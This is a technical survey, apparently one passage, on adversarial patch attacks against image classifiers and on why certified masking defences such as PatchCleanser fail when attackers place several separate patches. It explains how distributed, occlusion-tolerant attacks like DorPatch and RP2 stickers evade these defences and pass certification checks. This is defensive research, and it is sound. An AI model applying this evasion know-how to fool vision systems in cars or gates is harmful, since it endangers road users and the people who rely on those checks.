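# Multi-patch adversarial attacks and the single-patch assumption in patch defences

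## Adversarial patches, defences against them, and the assumption of a single patch

An adversarial patch is a restricted region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output. It may be a square pasted into a digital image or a printed sticker photographed with the rest of the scene. Attackers usually target either image classifiers, which return one label for the whole image, such as "stop sign", or object detectors, which return a labelled box for each object in view.

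Researchers have built many defences against such patches, and most assume that the attacker places only one patch, either in the whole image or on each object. A multi-patch attack violates this assumption by placing two or more separate patches in one image or on one object.

### From faint noise to a visible sticker

Early attacks on image models mostly changed every pixel slightly. The attacker computes which direction of change raises the model's error and shifts each pixel that way, keeping every change below a small bound so that a person sees no difference. This is awkward outside the laboratory because the attacker needs access to the image file. *DPatch* (2018), which extended patches to object detectors, calls such changes hardly feasible against web cameras or autonomous vehicles. Someone who tampers with a real object uses stickers or paint, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020)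 point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, and the object often fills only a small part of the picture.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to make their attack invisible. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a small printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

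Brown and colleagues made the sticker by repeatedly pasting a trial patch into a random photograph at a random place, size and angle, measuring the probability that the classifier gave to "toaster", and adjusting the patch's pixels to raise it. In symbols, they looked for the patch p that maximises the average of log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)), where A pastes p into image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation. Because they averaged over many images and locations, the finished patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well. They believe the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that holds several things, so it learns to base the label on the most salient one, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

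A patch attack can aim at a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or at any wrong label (an untargeted one). Against a detector, the attacker often wants an object to go undetected. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Thys and colleagues that hid a person from YOLO, a widely used detector, when the person carried it printed on paper. It also describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object in the picture, wherever the patch lies. Brown and colleagues had instead expected that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the rest of the scene would be unaffected. A patch's ability to act at a distance matters when deciding whether to count patches by image or by object, which is discussed later.

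### The threat model

A threat model is the stated set of changes that an attacker may make. For patches, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write it in a form that most later work shares. Let x be the clean image. Let r be a grid of the same size, with 0 at every pixel the attacker controls and 1 everywhere else, and let R be the set of all grids that the threat model permits. The attacker can then produce any image in the set

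A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ any image }

where ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with whatever content the attacker likes. There is no limit on how far a pixel may move. The attacker picks both the region and the content, and knows the model and the defence in full.

The set R encodes every assumption about the patch. If R contains all positions of one 24×24 square in a 224×224 image, it has 201 × 201 = 40,401 members. If it contains all pairs of such squares, it has more than 800 million, but the formula stays the same. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) lists the number, size, shape and location of patches as separate choices in its threat model.

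Chiang and colleagues note that a guarantee against square patches also covers any patch of another shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls a square need not use all of it. For the same reason, the guarantee covers two tiny stickers, as long as one allowed square encloses them both.

### Empirical and certified defences

Empirical defences are supported by tests against particular attacks, and those tests can mislead. Chiang and colleagues re-examined two defences that clean up an image before the classifier processes it. Local Gradient Smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital Watermarking masks out areas where the classifier's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. When the attacker ignored the defence and placed a 42×42 patch in a corner of the image, classifiers were correct on 78% of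 images with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking. When the attacker instead optimised the patch with the cleaning step included, which is called an adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively.

A certified defence uses a proof that, for a given image x with true label y, the defended model returns y for every image in A(x), so no adaptive attack within the threat model can succeed on x. The proof holds for only some images, so researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof's conditions hold. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst allowed attack, whereas testing with any one attack gives only an upper bound.

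PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image in two rounds and compares the resulting labels, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The threat model was one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. The 62.1% does not measure robustness to attacks outside this threat model. It also applies only to a labelled test set, because checking the proof requires the true label, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee the answer for an individual new picture.

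Defences also differ in whether they offer attack detection, which raises an alarm when an image seems to contain a patch, or recovery, which restores the correct output. Detection is weaker because an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose and leave the system with no answer, which is serious in a car with no human driver to take over. Certified figures for detection and recovery are therefore not directly comparable.

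### Three premises under one name

People who write "single patch" may mean any of three things.

The strictest version of the single-patch assumption allows one patch per image. In *MRCert*, for example, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) model a patch as one contiguous square and allow one "by default". The looser version allows one patch per object, so a picture of five people may contain five patches. This version suits attacks on detectors and matches a common physical set-up, used in *AdvScene* (2026), in which the attacker optimises a patch once and attaches it to a target object. Byrd Victorica and colleagues treat the two versions as distinct weaknesses in existing defences.

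The third premise is that all adversarial pixels lie in one bounded region whose maximum size the defender knows. *CertMask* (2025), for example, assumes a rectangle of known dimensions, placed anywhere in the image. This premise can fail even when there is only one patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a defence that does not depend on patch size against a single patch on each person, and the protection vanished as the patch grew. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) drops only the assumption that the size is known. It still takes the patch to be much smaller than the image and describes one patch at one location.

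A street scene shows how the premises can fail. Suppose a car's camera takes a 224×224-pixel picture of a junction with a stop sign 60 pixels wide, a pedestrian some way off to the side, and a parked van. The defence allows for a region of at most 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the picture.

| What the attacker does | Allowed under one patch per image? | Allowed under one patch per object? | Allowed under one region of at most 32×32? |
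|---|---|---|---|
| Puts one 20×20 sticker on the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Puts one 20×20 sticker on the sign and one on the pedestrian's jacket | No | Yes | No |
| Puts two 10×10 stickers at opposite edges of the sign | No | No | No |
| Puts two 10×10 stickers on the sign, 5 pixels apart | No | No | Yes |
| Hangs one 90×90 poster on the van | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the two attacks with 10×10 stickers covers 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture. A 32×32 square encloses the close pair, but the defender would have to allow for a 60×60 square to enclose the distant pair. That square covers about 7% of the picture, and the stickers leave nearly all of it untouched.

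The size premise can also fail as the car moves. When the distance to the sign halves, a sticker that filled 20×20 pixels fills roughly 40×40. A rule of one patch per object does not settle whether to count a poster on a bare wall, which belongs to no object. The patch by Liu and colleagues shows that such a poster could still do harm.

### Number and total area

Xiang and colleagues tested whether two small patches are about as harmful to PatchCleanser as one patch of their combined area, using 500 test images sampled from each of three datasets.

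| Threat model | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of pixels | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| One square, 2% of pixels | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% of pixels each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

The figures are certified accuracies. ImageNette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small images, also in ten categories. On ImageNet, doubling the area of a single patch lowered accuracy by 5 points, and splitting that doubled area into two freely placed patches lowered it by another 17. That gap is too large to be explained by sampling error in a sample of 500.

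The share of images with a proof of robustness fell. Nobody attacked these images with two patches, so the table does not show how many of them a real attacker would have caused the model to misclassify. It does show that limiting the total patch area in pixels is a poor substitute for limiting the number of patches, at least for a defence that masks them.

### Why researchers settled on one patch

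The single square became the standard problem partly because it was already hard. Chiang and colleagues, who published the first certified defence against patches, assumed a fixed-size square and had to check every position it could occupy. This can take more than a thousand separate calculations for a 32×32 image, and the method was impractical for ImageNet. Before PatchCleanser, the best certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square covering 2% of the image was 26.0%, and the defence that achieved it had a clean accuracy of only 54.6%. A second patch would probably have pushed most results too close to zero for anyone to tell better methods from worse ones.

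The other reason for testing against one square patch was to let readers compare results across groups. Xiang and colleagues give both reasons in *PatchCleanser*, where they call one square patch at any image location "an open research question". They note that the attacker can choose the patch's location and content and knows the defence fully, and that earlier work used the same setting. They do not treat this setting as a full description of what attackers do, and their paper also reports the two-patch results above.

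Attackers had used several pieces from the start. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers arranged to pass for graffiti or street art. Brown and colleagues cite this attack as earlier work, so it predates their patch, which gave the field its name.

Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) first computes a perturbation over the whole face of the sign, with a penalty that concentrates it where the classifier is most vulnerable. The attacker then restricts the perturbation to sticker-shaped areas at those spots and optimises them together, using photographs from many distances and angles and a term that favours printable colours. In later terminology, this is a distributed patch, a perturbation made of separate pieces that the attacker optimises jointly.

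With the most successful sticker design, an American road sign classifier misclassified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 stationary test positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. It did so in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken from a car driving towards the sign. A second design that imitated written graffiti succeeded in two thirds of the stationary positions.

These results are limited because the attacker had full access to the classifier and the experimenters cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random cropping, the targeted success rate averaged 70%. The tests also did not include a detector, which would have had to locate the sign first.

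Other groups also used multiple patches. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) includes RP2 among its established attacks and adds variants that also produce multiple stickers. The surveillance survey describes Universal Physical Camouflage, which trains multiple patches against a detector, including patches for a person's face, arms and legs.

Defenders have nevertheless kept assuming a single patch. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 17 certified defences and found that most certify against one small patch, though "a powerful attacker in the physical world might place multiple adversarial patches". They found only three works with non-trivial certified results against two patches. Three years later, Zhou and colleagues do consider images with two patches in MRCert,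 because certifying a picture that may already contain a patch requires working out what a further patch could do to it. Their guarantee still assumes that every picture the system receives is either clean or contains one patch.

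## How masking defences depend on there being one patch

A masking defence covers part of the picture, for example with a grey rectangle, before classifying it. If the mask hides the whole patch, the attacker's pixels no longer reach the classifier, which will still give the right label if it copes with partly hidden pictures. The defender does not know where the patch is, so Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to try a fixed set of masks in turn. Their method works because one mask in the set always hides the whole patch, but no mask in the set hides both patches when two lie far apart.

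Later defences reuse PatchCleanser's procedure. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) builds on it to protect classifiers that return several labels per picture, and ranks it as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) moves it to a layer inside the classifier to save computation, and again allows the attacker one region anywhere in the picture. ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detectors.

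### The covering mask set

A mask m is a grid like the threat model's r, but its zeros mark the pixels it hides instead of those the attacker controls. A set of masks M is a covering mask set for the permitted regions R if

for every r ∈ R there is an m ∈ M with m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

Wherever r is 0, m must then be 0 too, so this one mask hides the entire patch. A mask at every possible position would meet the condition, but the classifier would have to run tens of thousands of times per picture. Xiang and colleagues use fewer and larger masks. Along one axis of an image n pixels long, with a patch at most p pixels long and a budget of k masks, they compute

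stride s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and mask width w = p + s − 1.

The masks start at positions 0, s, 2s and so on, with a last one flush with the far edge. Each mask is s − 1 pixels wider than the patch, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. A patch that sticks out beyond the right edge of the first mask must start at pixel s or later, which is where the second mask begins.

For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, which is about 2% of the pixels, six positions along each axis give 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. Each mask hides four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. On 5,000 ImageNet images, going from 36 masks to four cut the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

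### Two rounds and three exits

Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately and records the classifier's label. The labels usually all agree on a clean picture, but here a mask that hides the patch gives "dog" and most of the others give "cat". The algorithm takes the most frequent label as the majority label and treats every mask that gave a different one as a disagreer.

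Trusting a disagreeing mask straight away would be unsafe, because the attacker knows the masks and can design a patch that yields a third label, say "fox", when a mask covers only part of it. In the second round, the algorithm keeps one disagreeing mask in place, adds every mask in the set to it in turn, and classifies each result. If the first mask already hides the patch, the second masks fall on clean pixels and the label should stay "dog". If the first mask has missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and the label should change.

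The procedure can end in three ways:

1. All labels in the first round agree, and the algorithm returns that label.
2. All second-round labels for some disagreeing mask agree, and the algorithm returns that mask's label.
3. No disagreeing mask passes the second round, and the algorithm returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues also describe an alternative second round that needs less computation and compares masks with different labels in pairs. It has the same guarantee but slightly lower clean accuracy, and it leaves the first exit unchanged.

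### The theorem and the line that needs one patch

The guarantee rests on a property that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. A classifier F has it for a clean image x with true label y if

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀, m₁ ∈ M.

The two masks may be the same, so two-mask correctness includes correctness under each mask alone. By the theorem, if M covers R and F has two-mask correctness on x, then double masking returns y for every attacked image x′ in A(x).

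To prove it, take any x′ in A(x). The covering property gives the line on which everything else depends:

**There is one mask m\* in M that hides every adversarial pixel, so x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*.**

The first exit cannot return a wrong label, because m\* gives F(x′ ⊙ m\*) = F(x ⊙ m\*) = y. At least one first-round label is therefore correct, so if they all agree, they agree on y. The second exit cannot return a wrong label either, because the algorithm pairs every disagreeing mask m with m\*. That pair gives F(x ⊙ m ⊙ m\*) = y, so any label the second round agrees on must be y.

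The third exit could return a wrong label only if the majority label were wrong. In that case, m\* would disagree with the majority. By two-mask correctness, every second mask added to m\* would give y, so the algorithm would already have returned y through the second exit.

Xiang and colleagues certify a labelled test image by checking every pair of masks on the clean image. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. The table shows their results for a Vision Transformer, a standard type of image classifier, against one square patch anywhere in the image.

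| Test set | Patch, share of pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The same classifier without a defence is correct on 84.8% of ImageNet, so the masks barely reduce accuracy on clean pictures. The 62.1% is an average, and results vary widely between kinds of object. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of the images of a screen. Small objects generally did worse because a mask can hide them completely.

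Certified accuracy rises when the classifier classifies masked images more accurately. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on images with masks chosen to cause the most error. They first picked the mask that raised the classifier's error most, then the second mask that raised it most in combination with the first. Certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 3% patch rose from 58.1% to 62.3%. This training makes two-mask correctness hold for more images, but it doesn't help meet the covering condition, and the threat model is still a single square patch.

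### A counterexample on twelve cells

A one-dimensional image can show how the guarantee fails. Suppose the image is a strip of 12 cells, numbered 0 to 11, with a patch two cells long and a budget of four masks. The formulas give a stride of ⌈11 / 4⌉ = 3 and a mask width of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The masks start at cells 0, 3, 6 and 8, so every pair of neighbouring cells lies entirely within at least one mask.

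Suppose the strip shows a dog and the classifier has two-mask correctness on it. The attacker first places a patch on cells 0–1 that forces the label "cat", then adds another on cells 10–11 that forces the same label by itself.

| Cells the mask hides | Label with a patch on 0–1 | Label with patches on 0–1 and 10–11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | dog | cat |
| 3–6 | cat | cat |
| 6–9 | cat | cat |
| 8–11 | cat | cat |

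With one patch, mask 0–3 gives "dog" and the other three masks give "cat". Adding any second mask to mask 0–3 still gives "dog", so the algorithm returns "dog" through the second exit. With two patches, mask 0–3 leaves the right-hand patch visible, mask 8–11 leaves the left-hand one visible, and the middle masks leave both visible. All four masks give "cat", so the algorithm returns "cat" through the first exit. Masks 0–3 and 8–11 together would have hidden both patches and restored "dog", but the algorithm tries pairs only when the first-round results differ.

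Two patches can defeat a single mask without sitting at opposite ends of the strip. Two non-overlapping two-cell patches fit on the strip in 45 ways, and one mask can hide both in only four of them. Even when the patches touch, as on cells 2–3 and 4–5, there may be no one mask that hides both.

Assuming a larger patch would not help either, because a mask that hides both ends of the strip hides the whole strip. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and to 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. For several patches, Xiang and colleagues instead build the mask set from combinations of masks, which takes much more computation.

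### What the two patches must be able to do

The first round agrees on "cat" only if each patch works while a mask hides the other. An attack fails if its patches work only together. Suppose the label changes to "cat" only when both patches are visible. Masks 0–3 and 8–11 then give "dog", and the two middle masks give "cat". If the algorithm breaks this tie in favour of "cat", mask 0–3 is a disagreer, passes the second round and yields "dog". If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of "dog", the middle masks are the disagreers. Each fails the second round when the algorithm adds mask 0–3, and the third exit returns "dog".

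The attacker can also get a wrong label through the third exit more easily than through a unanimous first round, because the second patch only has to change the label behind one extra mask. Suppose the left-hand patch forces "cat" as before, and the right-hand patch is too weak to change the label by itself. In the first round, mask 0–3 correctly gives "dog" and the other three give "cat". Now suppose the weak patch can turn the label to "fox" when masks 0–3 and 6–9 together hide much of the dog. The second-round labels for mask 0–3 then disagree, so the algorithm discards the only correct answer and returns the majority label, "cat".

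Patches that work by themselves are easy to make against an undefended classifier. Xiang and colleagues optimised a patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With 100 optimisation steps and one random location, the undefended Vision Transformer stayed correct on 1.7% of them. With 200 steps and a choice of ten random locations, it was wrong on every picture. These tests used one patch at a time and no masks, whereas the attack on the strip needs patches that still work when masks are applied. An attacker who knows the mask set can include it in the optimisation. DorPatch, a distributed patch attack, optimises its pieces to keep working when parts of the image are hidden.

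### What the guarantee means for someone who deploys the defence

The counterexample does not refute the theorem. If R contains only single patches, a picture with two distant patches is not in A(x), so the theorem does not apply to it.

Anyone who installs PatchCleanser in a car or at an entrance gate has to judge whether an attacker could place two patches there. If so, accuracy under attack could be above or below 62.1%, and the certificate does not show which.

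An operator who logs disagreements between masks would also miss this failure. The one-mask labels all agree for the strip with two strong patches, as they normally do for a clean picture, so the defence returns a label at the first exit in both cases.

An operator could run the certification check on each incoming picture, as Zhou and colleagues discuss in *MRCert*. The true label of a new picture is unknown, so the check tests whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked picture. *MRCert* proves that if a clean picture passes, no version of it with a patch that fools the classifier can pass, even when double masking recovers the right label. The attacked picture fails because the mask that hides the patch restores the true label, which differs from the label the classifier gives the unmasked picture.

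In an experiment on 500 ImageNet pictures, each attacked with one 16×16 patch, PATCHCURE returned the right label for 67.6% of the pictures. But of those on which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier, PATCHCURE certified none, while MRCert certified 35.1%.

A failed check still warns of an attack, whether the picture contains one patch or two. On the strip, the label is "dog" when masks 0–3 and 8–11 are applied together but "cat" when the picture is unmasked, so the check fails and exposes the attack. MRCert starts by running this test on all pairs of masks, before it returns any label. If the test fails, it looks for one mask that, once applied, keeps the label the same whichever two further masks are added. Such a mask should exist if the picture contains one patch. If MRCert finds none, it assumes that there are two or more patches and tries to recover the label by applying a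 pair of masks, but it issues no certificate. The extra safety requires hundreds of classifier runs on every clean picture, whereas PatchCleanser needs 36.

### One round of masks

*CertMask* drops the second round. It arranges the masks so that exactly six of them fully cover a patch, wherever the patch is. If all the labels agree, the algorithm returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% against one patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of classifier.

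That comparison calls for some caution even with one patch, because an attacker might make a wrong label appear six times as well. The four theorems in *CertMask* concern how many masks hide a patch, and none of them rules out this case, which PatchCleanser's second round is designed to settle. Two distant patches cause a more basic failure, because every mask leaves at least one of them visible. If each patch can force the label "cat" by itself, all the labels agree and the algorithm returns "cat".

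### Masks used only to raise an alarm

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) used masks before PatchCleanser did, but only to detect attacks, not to recover the correct prediction. It assumes that the attacker controls one square of limited size anywhere in the image. To protect 28×28 images of handwritten digits from patches of up to 5×5 pixels, the defence slides a 7×7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each of the 22×22 positions.

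The grey square is two pixels longer and wider than the sticker. Unless the sticker is near the edge of the image, the square therefore hides it completely at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3×3 block in the grid of labels. McCoyd and colleagues examine every 3×3 block. If all nine labels in a block match, the block counts as a vote for that label. Otherwise it doesn't count. If all the votes are for one label, the defence returns that label. If there are votes for different labels, it raises an alarm.

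Suppose a sticker makes a "1" look like a "2". The blocks that leave the sticker visible vote for "2", the block that hides it votes for "1", and the alarm goes off. The attacker can avoid the alarm only if every block votes for "1", in which case the attack has failed.

The full version replaces strict agreement with a threshold. A block votes for a label if the classifier's average confidence in that label, after dropping the lowest of the nine scores, reaches the threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but certifies fewer images. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 stickers, one setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, and another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. When Xiang and colleagues ran this defence on ImageNet with PatchCleanser's masks, it certified up to 74.3% of images against a 2% patch. Certification here means only that an attack will either fail or set off the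 alarm.

McCoyd and colleagues certify a clean image if every block in it votes for the correct label. They argue that "a single sticker" always leaves at least one block that the attacker can't affect. That block still votes for the correct label, so a vote for any other label triggers the alarm.

Two stickers exploit the same weakness here as in PatchCleanser. With one sticker near the top left of the "1" and another near the bottom right, the 7×7 square can touch only one at a time, so the other stays fully visible. If each sticker forces "2" by itself, all 484 positions give "2", every block votes for "2", and the defence returns "2" without raising an alarm.

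The attacker again needs only one strong sticker and one weaker one, because blocks that abstain do not trigger the alarm. The strong sticker has to produce "2" wherever it is visible. Where the grey square hides the strong sticker, the weaker one only has to keep the average confidence in "1" below the threshold. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore makes two stickers harder to detect.

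## Attacks that spread the patch over separate places

On the twelve-cell strip, two distant patches defeat a masking defence if each still works while a mask hides the other. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) built an attack with many more pieces and tested it on PatchCleanser. In the threat model's notation, they replaced the set R of single squares with the set of all collections of small, separate pieces whose total area stays within a budget. A budget of 3% of the pixels allows about 30 pieces on an ImageNet picture.

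DorPatch is a distributed patch because the attacker optimises all its pieces together for one particular picture. He et al. give this attacker full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the defence, and they limit how far the pixels may change so that the pieces blend into the picture. This attacker is weaker in both respects than the one PatchCleanser allows for, who knows the defence and may fill a patch with anything, but has the extra freedom to place the pieces apart.

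### Wide distribution and tolerance of occlusion

DorPatch spreads its pieces across the whole image, so no single mask hides them all. When a mask covers some of the pieces, the visible ones still make the model predict the wrong label.

Spreading the pieces breaks the covering condition, but the attack still fails if the pieces depend on each other to work, as they tend to when an attacker optimises them jointly.

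The wrong label must also be the same under every mask, because any disagreement between predictions triggers the second round of masking. DorPatch therefore picks one wrong label for each picture, even when the attacker would accept any wrong label.

### Results against PatchCleanser

He et al. used the ResNet classifiers that PatchCleanser's developers had published, which were already trained to classify partly hidden images. They drew 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of three datasets. They varied the total patch area and configured PatchCleanser to defend against patches covering 3%, 6% or 12% of the image.

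They compared DorPatch with RP2, the sticker attack on stop signs, and with several attacks that use one contiguous patch. One of these, LaVAN, puts its patch at a random spot. The table gives ImageNet results as ranges across PatchCleanser's three set-ups. The last column counts wrong answers that also pass PatchCleanser's certification check, discussed below.

| Patch area | Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Wrong label that passes the check |
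|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | LaVAN | 6.2% | 86.3–90.6% | 0% |
| 3% | RP2 | 0.0% | 56.4–63.0% | 0–0.8% |
| 3% | DorPatch | 4.4% | 9.8–11.2% | 38.1–49.8% |
| 6% | LaVAN | 1.2% | 82.8–86.7% | 0% |
| 6% | RP2 | 0.0% | 25.8–43.2% | 0.4–2.7% |
| 6% | DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.2% | 57.6–80.9% |
| 12% | LaVAN | 0.0% | 76.2–81.6% | 0% |
| 12% | RP2 | 0.0% | 16.7–22.2% | 0.8–5.5% |
| 12% | DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.0% | 75.8–87.1% |

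Accuracy without an attack is 100% by construction, so these figures cannot be compared with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1%, which is measured on all test pictures. With 1,000 pictures per test, sampling error is at most about three percentage points, far less than the gaps between the attacks.

Without a defence, all three attacks succeed almost every time. PatchCleanser restores most of the accuracy lost to LaVAN but very little of the accuracy lost to DorPatch. Optimising the position of a contiguous patch as well does not make the attack more effective. LOAP, which does this, left accuracy at 86.4–89.9% with a 3% patch. The pattern is the same on the other two datasets. At 3%, accuracy under DorPatch with PatchCleanser was about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 6–7% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

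### Why tolerance of occlusion matters more

He et al. removed each property from DorPatch in turn and repeated the 3% test on ImageNet. When they no longer pushed the pieces to spread evenly, accuracy with PatchCleanser stayed at 9.0–10.9%. When they no longer optimised the pieces to survive occlusion, accuracy rose to 86.7–89.8%, about the same as under LaVAN.

The two properties are not fully independent, because a patch that must work wherever a mask falls cannot sit in one small place. Optimising a patch to withstand occlusion therefore probably also spreads its pieces, so the first of these tests does not show that a compact patch would have done as well.

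The result for LaVAN's largest patch, which covers 12% of the picture, supports the same conclusion. By the formulas given earlier, PatchCleanser's masks for a 3% patch are 69 pixels wide and cover 9.5% of the picture, so none of them can hide the whole patch. PatchCleanser's proof therefore did not apply, but the defence still restored accuracy to 76.2%, presumably because hiding part of the patch was enough to break it.

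RP2's results fall in between. Its stickers lie apart, but they are not optimised to withstand masking. He and colleagues conclude that RP2 cannot evade PatchCleanser, but their figures support that only for small area budgets, and even then only loosely. When the stickers covered 12% of the picture, PatchCleanser returned a wrong label for more than three quarters of the images, so this 2017 attack, designed before PatchCleanser existed, can evade it by using more area.

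At 3%, RP2 also did much more damage than a version of DorPatch without occlusion tolerance, although both attacks spread their pieces. One likely reason is that this test did not limit how conspicuous RP2's stickers could be.

### More masks, larger masks and other defences

A defender could apply two masks at once if one cannot hide the pieces. He et al. tried this on ImageNet with every pair of PatchCleanser's masks. Accuracy rose from about 10% to about 16% under a 3% DorPatch attack, and from 1.2% to between 3.1% and 4.3% under a 6% attack. Two masks can hide only two places, and the pieces lie in many more. The test does not measure the full defence with two masks because it omitted the second round of masking, which took too much computation.

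Larger masks would hide more pieces at once, but setting up PatchCleanser for a 12% patch instead of a 3% one raised accuracy under the 3% attack by only one point, to 11.2%. Larger masks also hide more of the object, which is a problem for traffic signs because a single mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images in GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs.

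Saxena and Verma then trained a classifier on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, most often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. Against patches optimised for each image, the defended classifier classified 85.7% of images correctly, up from 74.6% with normal training. The guarantee still covers only a patch that fits inside one mask, so it does not cover stickers spread across a sign, like those of RP2.

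DorPatch also weakened defences that do not use PatchCleanser's masks. He and colleagues tested it against Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, the two clean-up defences that Chiang and colleagues had broken with adaptive attacks. Although DorPatch was not adapted to either defence, a 3% attack cut accuracy to 35.9% and 19.6% respectively. Under LaVAN, accuracy was 99.8% and 98.7%. Those two figures are questionable because they exceed the same defended classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures, 96.0% and 90.9%.

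The single-patch assumption can also enter through training. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in these tests was trained on pictures with an adversarial rectangle covering 12% of the image. When DorPatch spread the same area over separate pieces, the classifier was correct on 0.9% of the pictures. When DorPatch used a quarter of that area, it was correct on 29.6%. Another classifier, trained against faint changes to every pixel, did better, getting 13.0% and 57.3% of the pictures right.

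He and colleagues argue that attacks like DorPatch can evade every certified defence that assumes a bounded patch. They tested only one certified defence, PatchCleanser, so their claim about the others is inferred from how those defences work.

### Printed pieces

Separate pieces are harder to put up than one sticker, but He and colleagues managed it on two printed photographs of street signs. They fixed the prints to a wall, cut out the pieces of a patch covering 12% of the image, and stuck the pieces on. They then photographed the prints from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in different lighting, and classified 1,000 frames for each test.

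Without a defence, the classifier was wrong on every frame with DorPatch. With PatchCleanser, it was correct on between 1.4% and 2.4% of them. The comparison attack was a single contiguous patch by Bai and colleagues that blends into its surroundings. PatchCleanser raised accuracy under that patch from 16.0% to about 91% with its two smaller mask sizes and to 66.4% with the largest. DorPatch took about 30 minutes to prepare, compared with five for the single patch.

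The thousand frames all come from two flat photographs seen at close range, and the experimenters cropped each frame around the centre. The result shows that the pieces still work after printing and a change of angle, but not how well the attack would work on a road. Eykholt and colleagues did test RP2 on a road, using a real stop sign, but without a defence.

DorPatch also depends heavily on access to the classifier. When He and colleagues optimised a 6% patch on one classifier and applied it to another, it succeeded on 45.3% of the pictures.

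### Wrong labels that pass the certification check

PatchCleanser certifies a picture if its label stays the same under every pair of masks. He et al. ran this check on attacked pictures and measured the share that passed with a wrong label, which they call the certified rate of patched examples. With a 3% patch on ImageNet, this rate was 38–50% for DorPatch and zero for every contiguous patch.

Two patches cannot normally pass this check. Suppose a clean picture x has the true label y and keeps it under every pair of masks. The attacker adds two patches, and the resulting picture x′ gets the wrong label z. If each patch is small enough for a mask, one mask m₁ hides the first and another mask m₂ hides the second. With both masks on, no adversarial pixel remains, so

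F(x′ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = F(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y.

To pass the check, x′ would have to be labelled z under every pair of masks, including this one. The argument fails only if the clean picture would not pass the check, because the two masks alone might then produce the wrong label.

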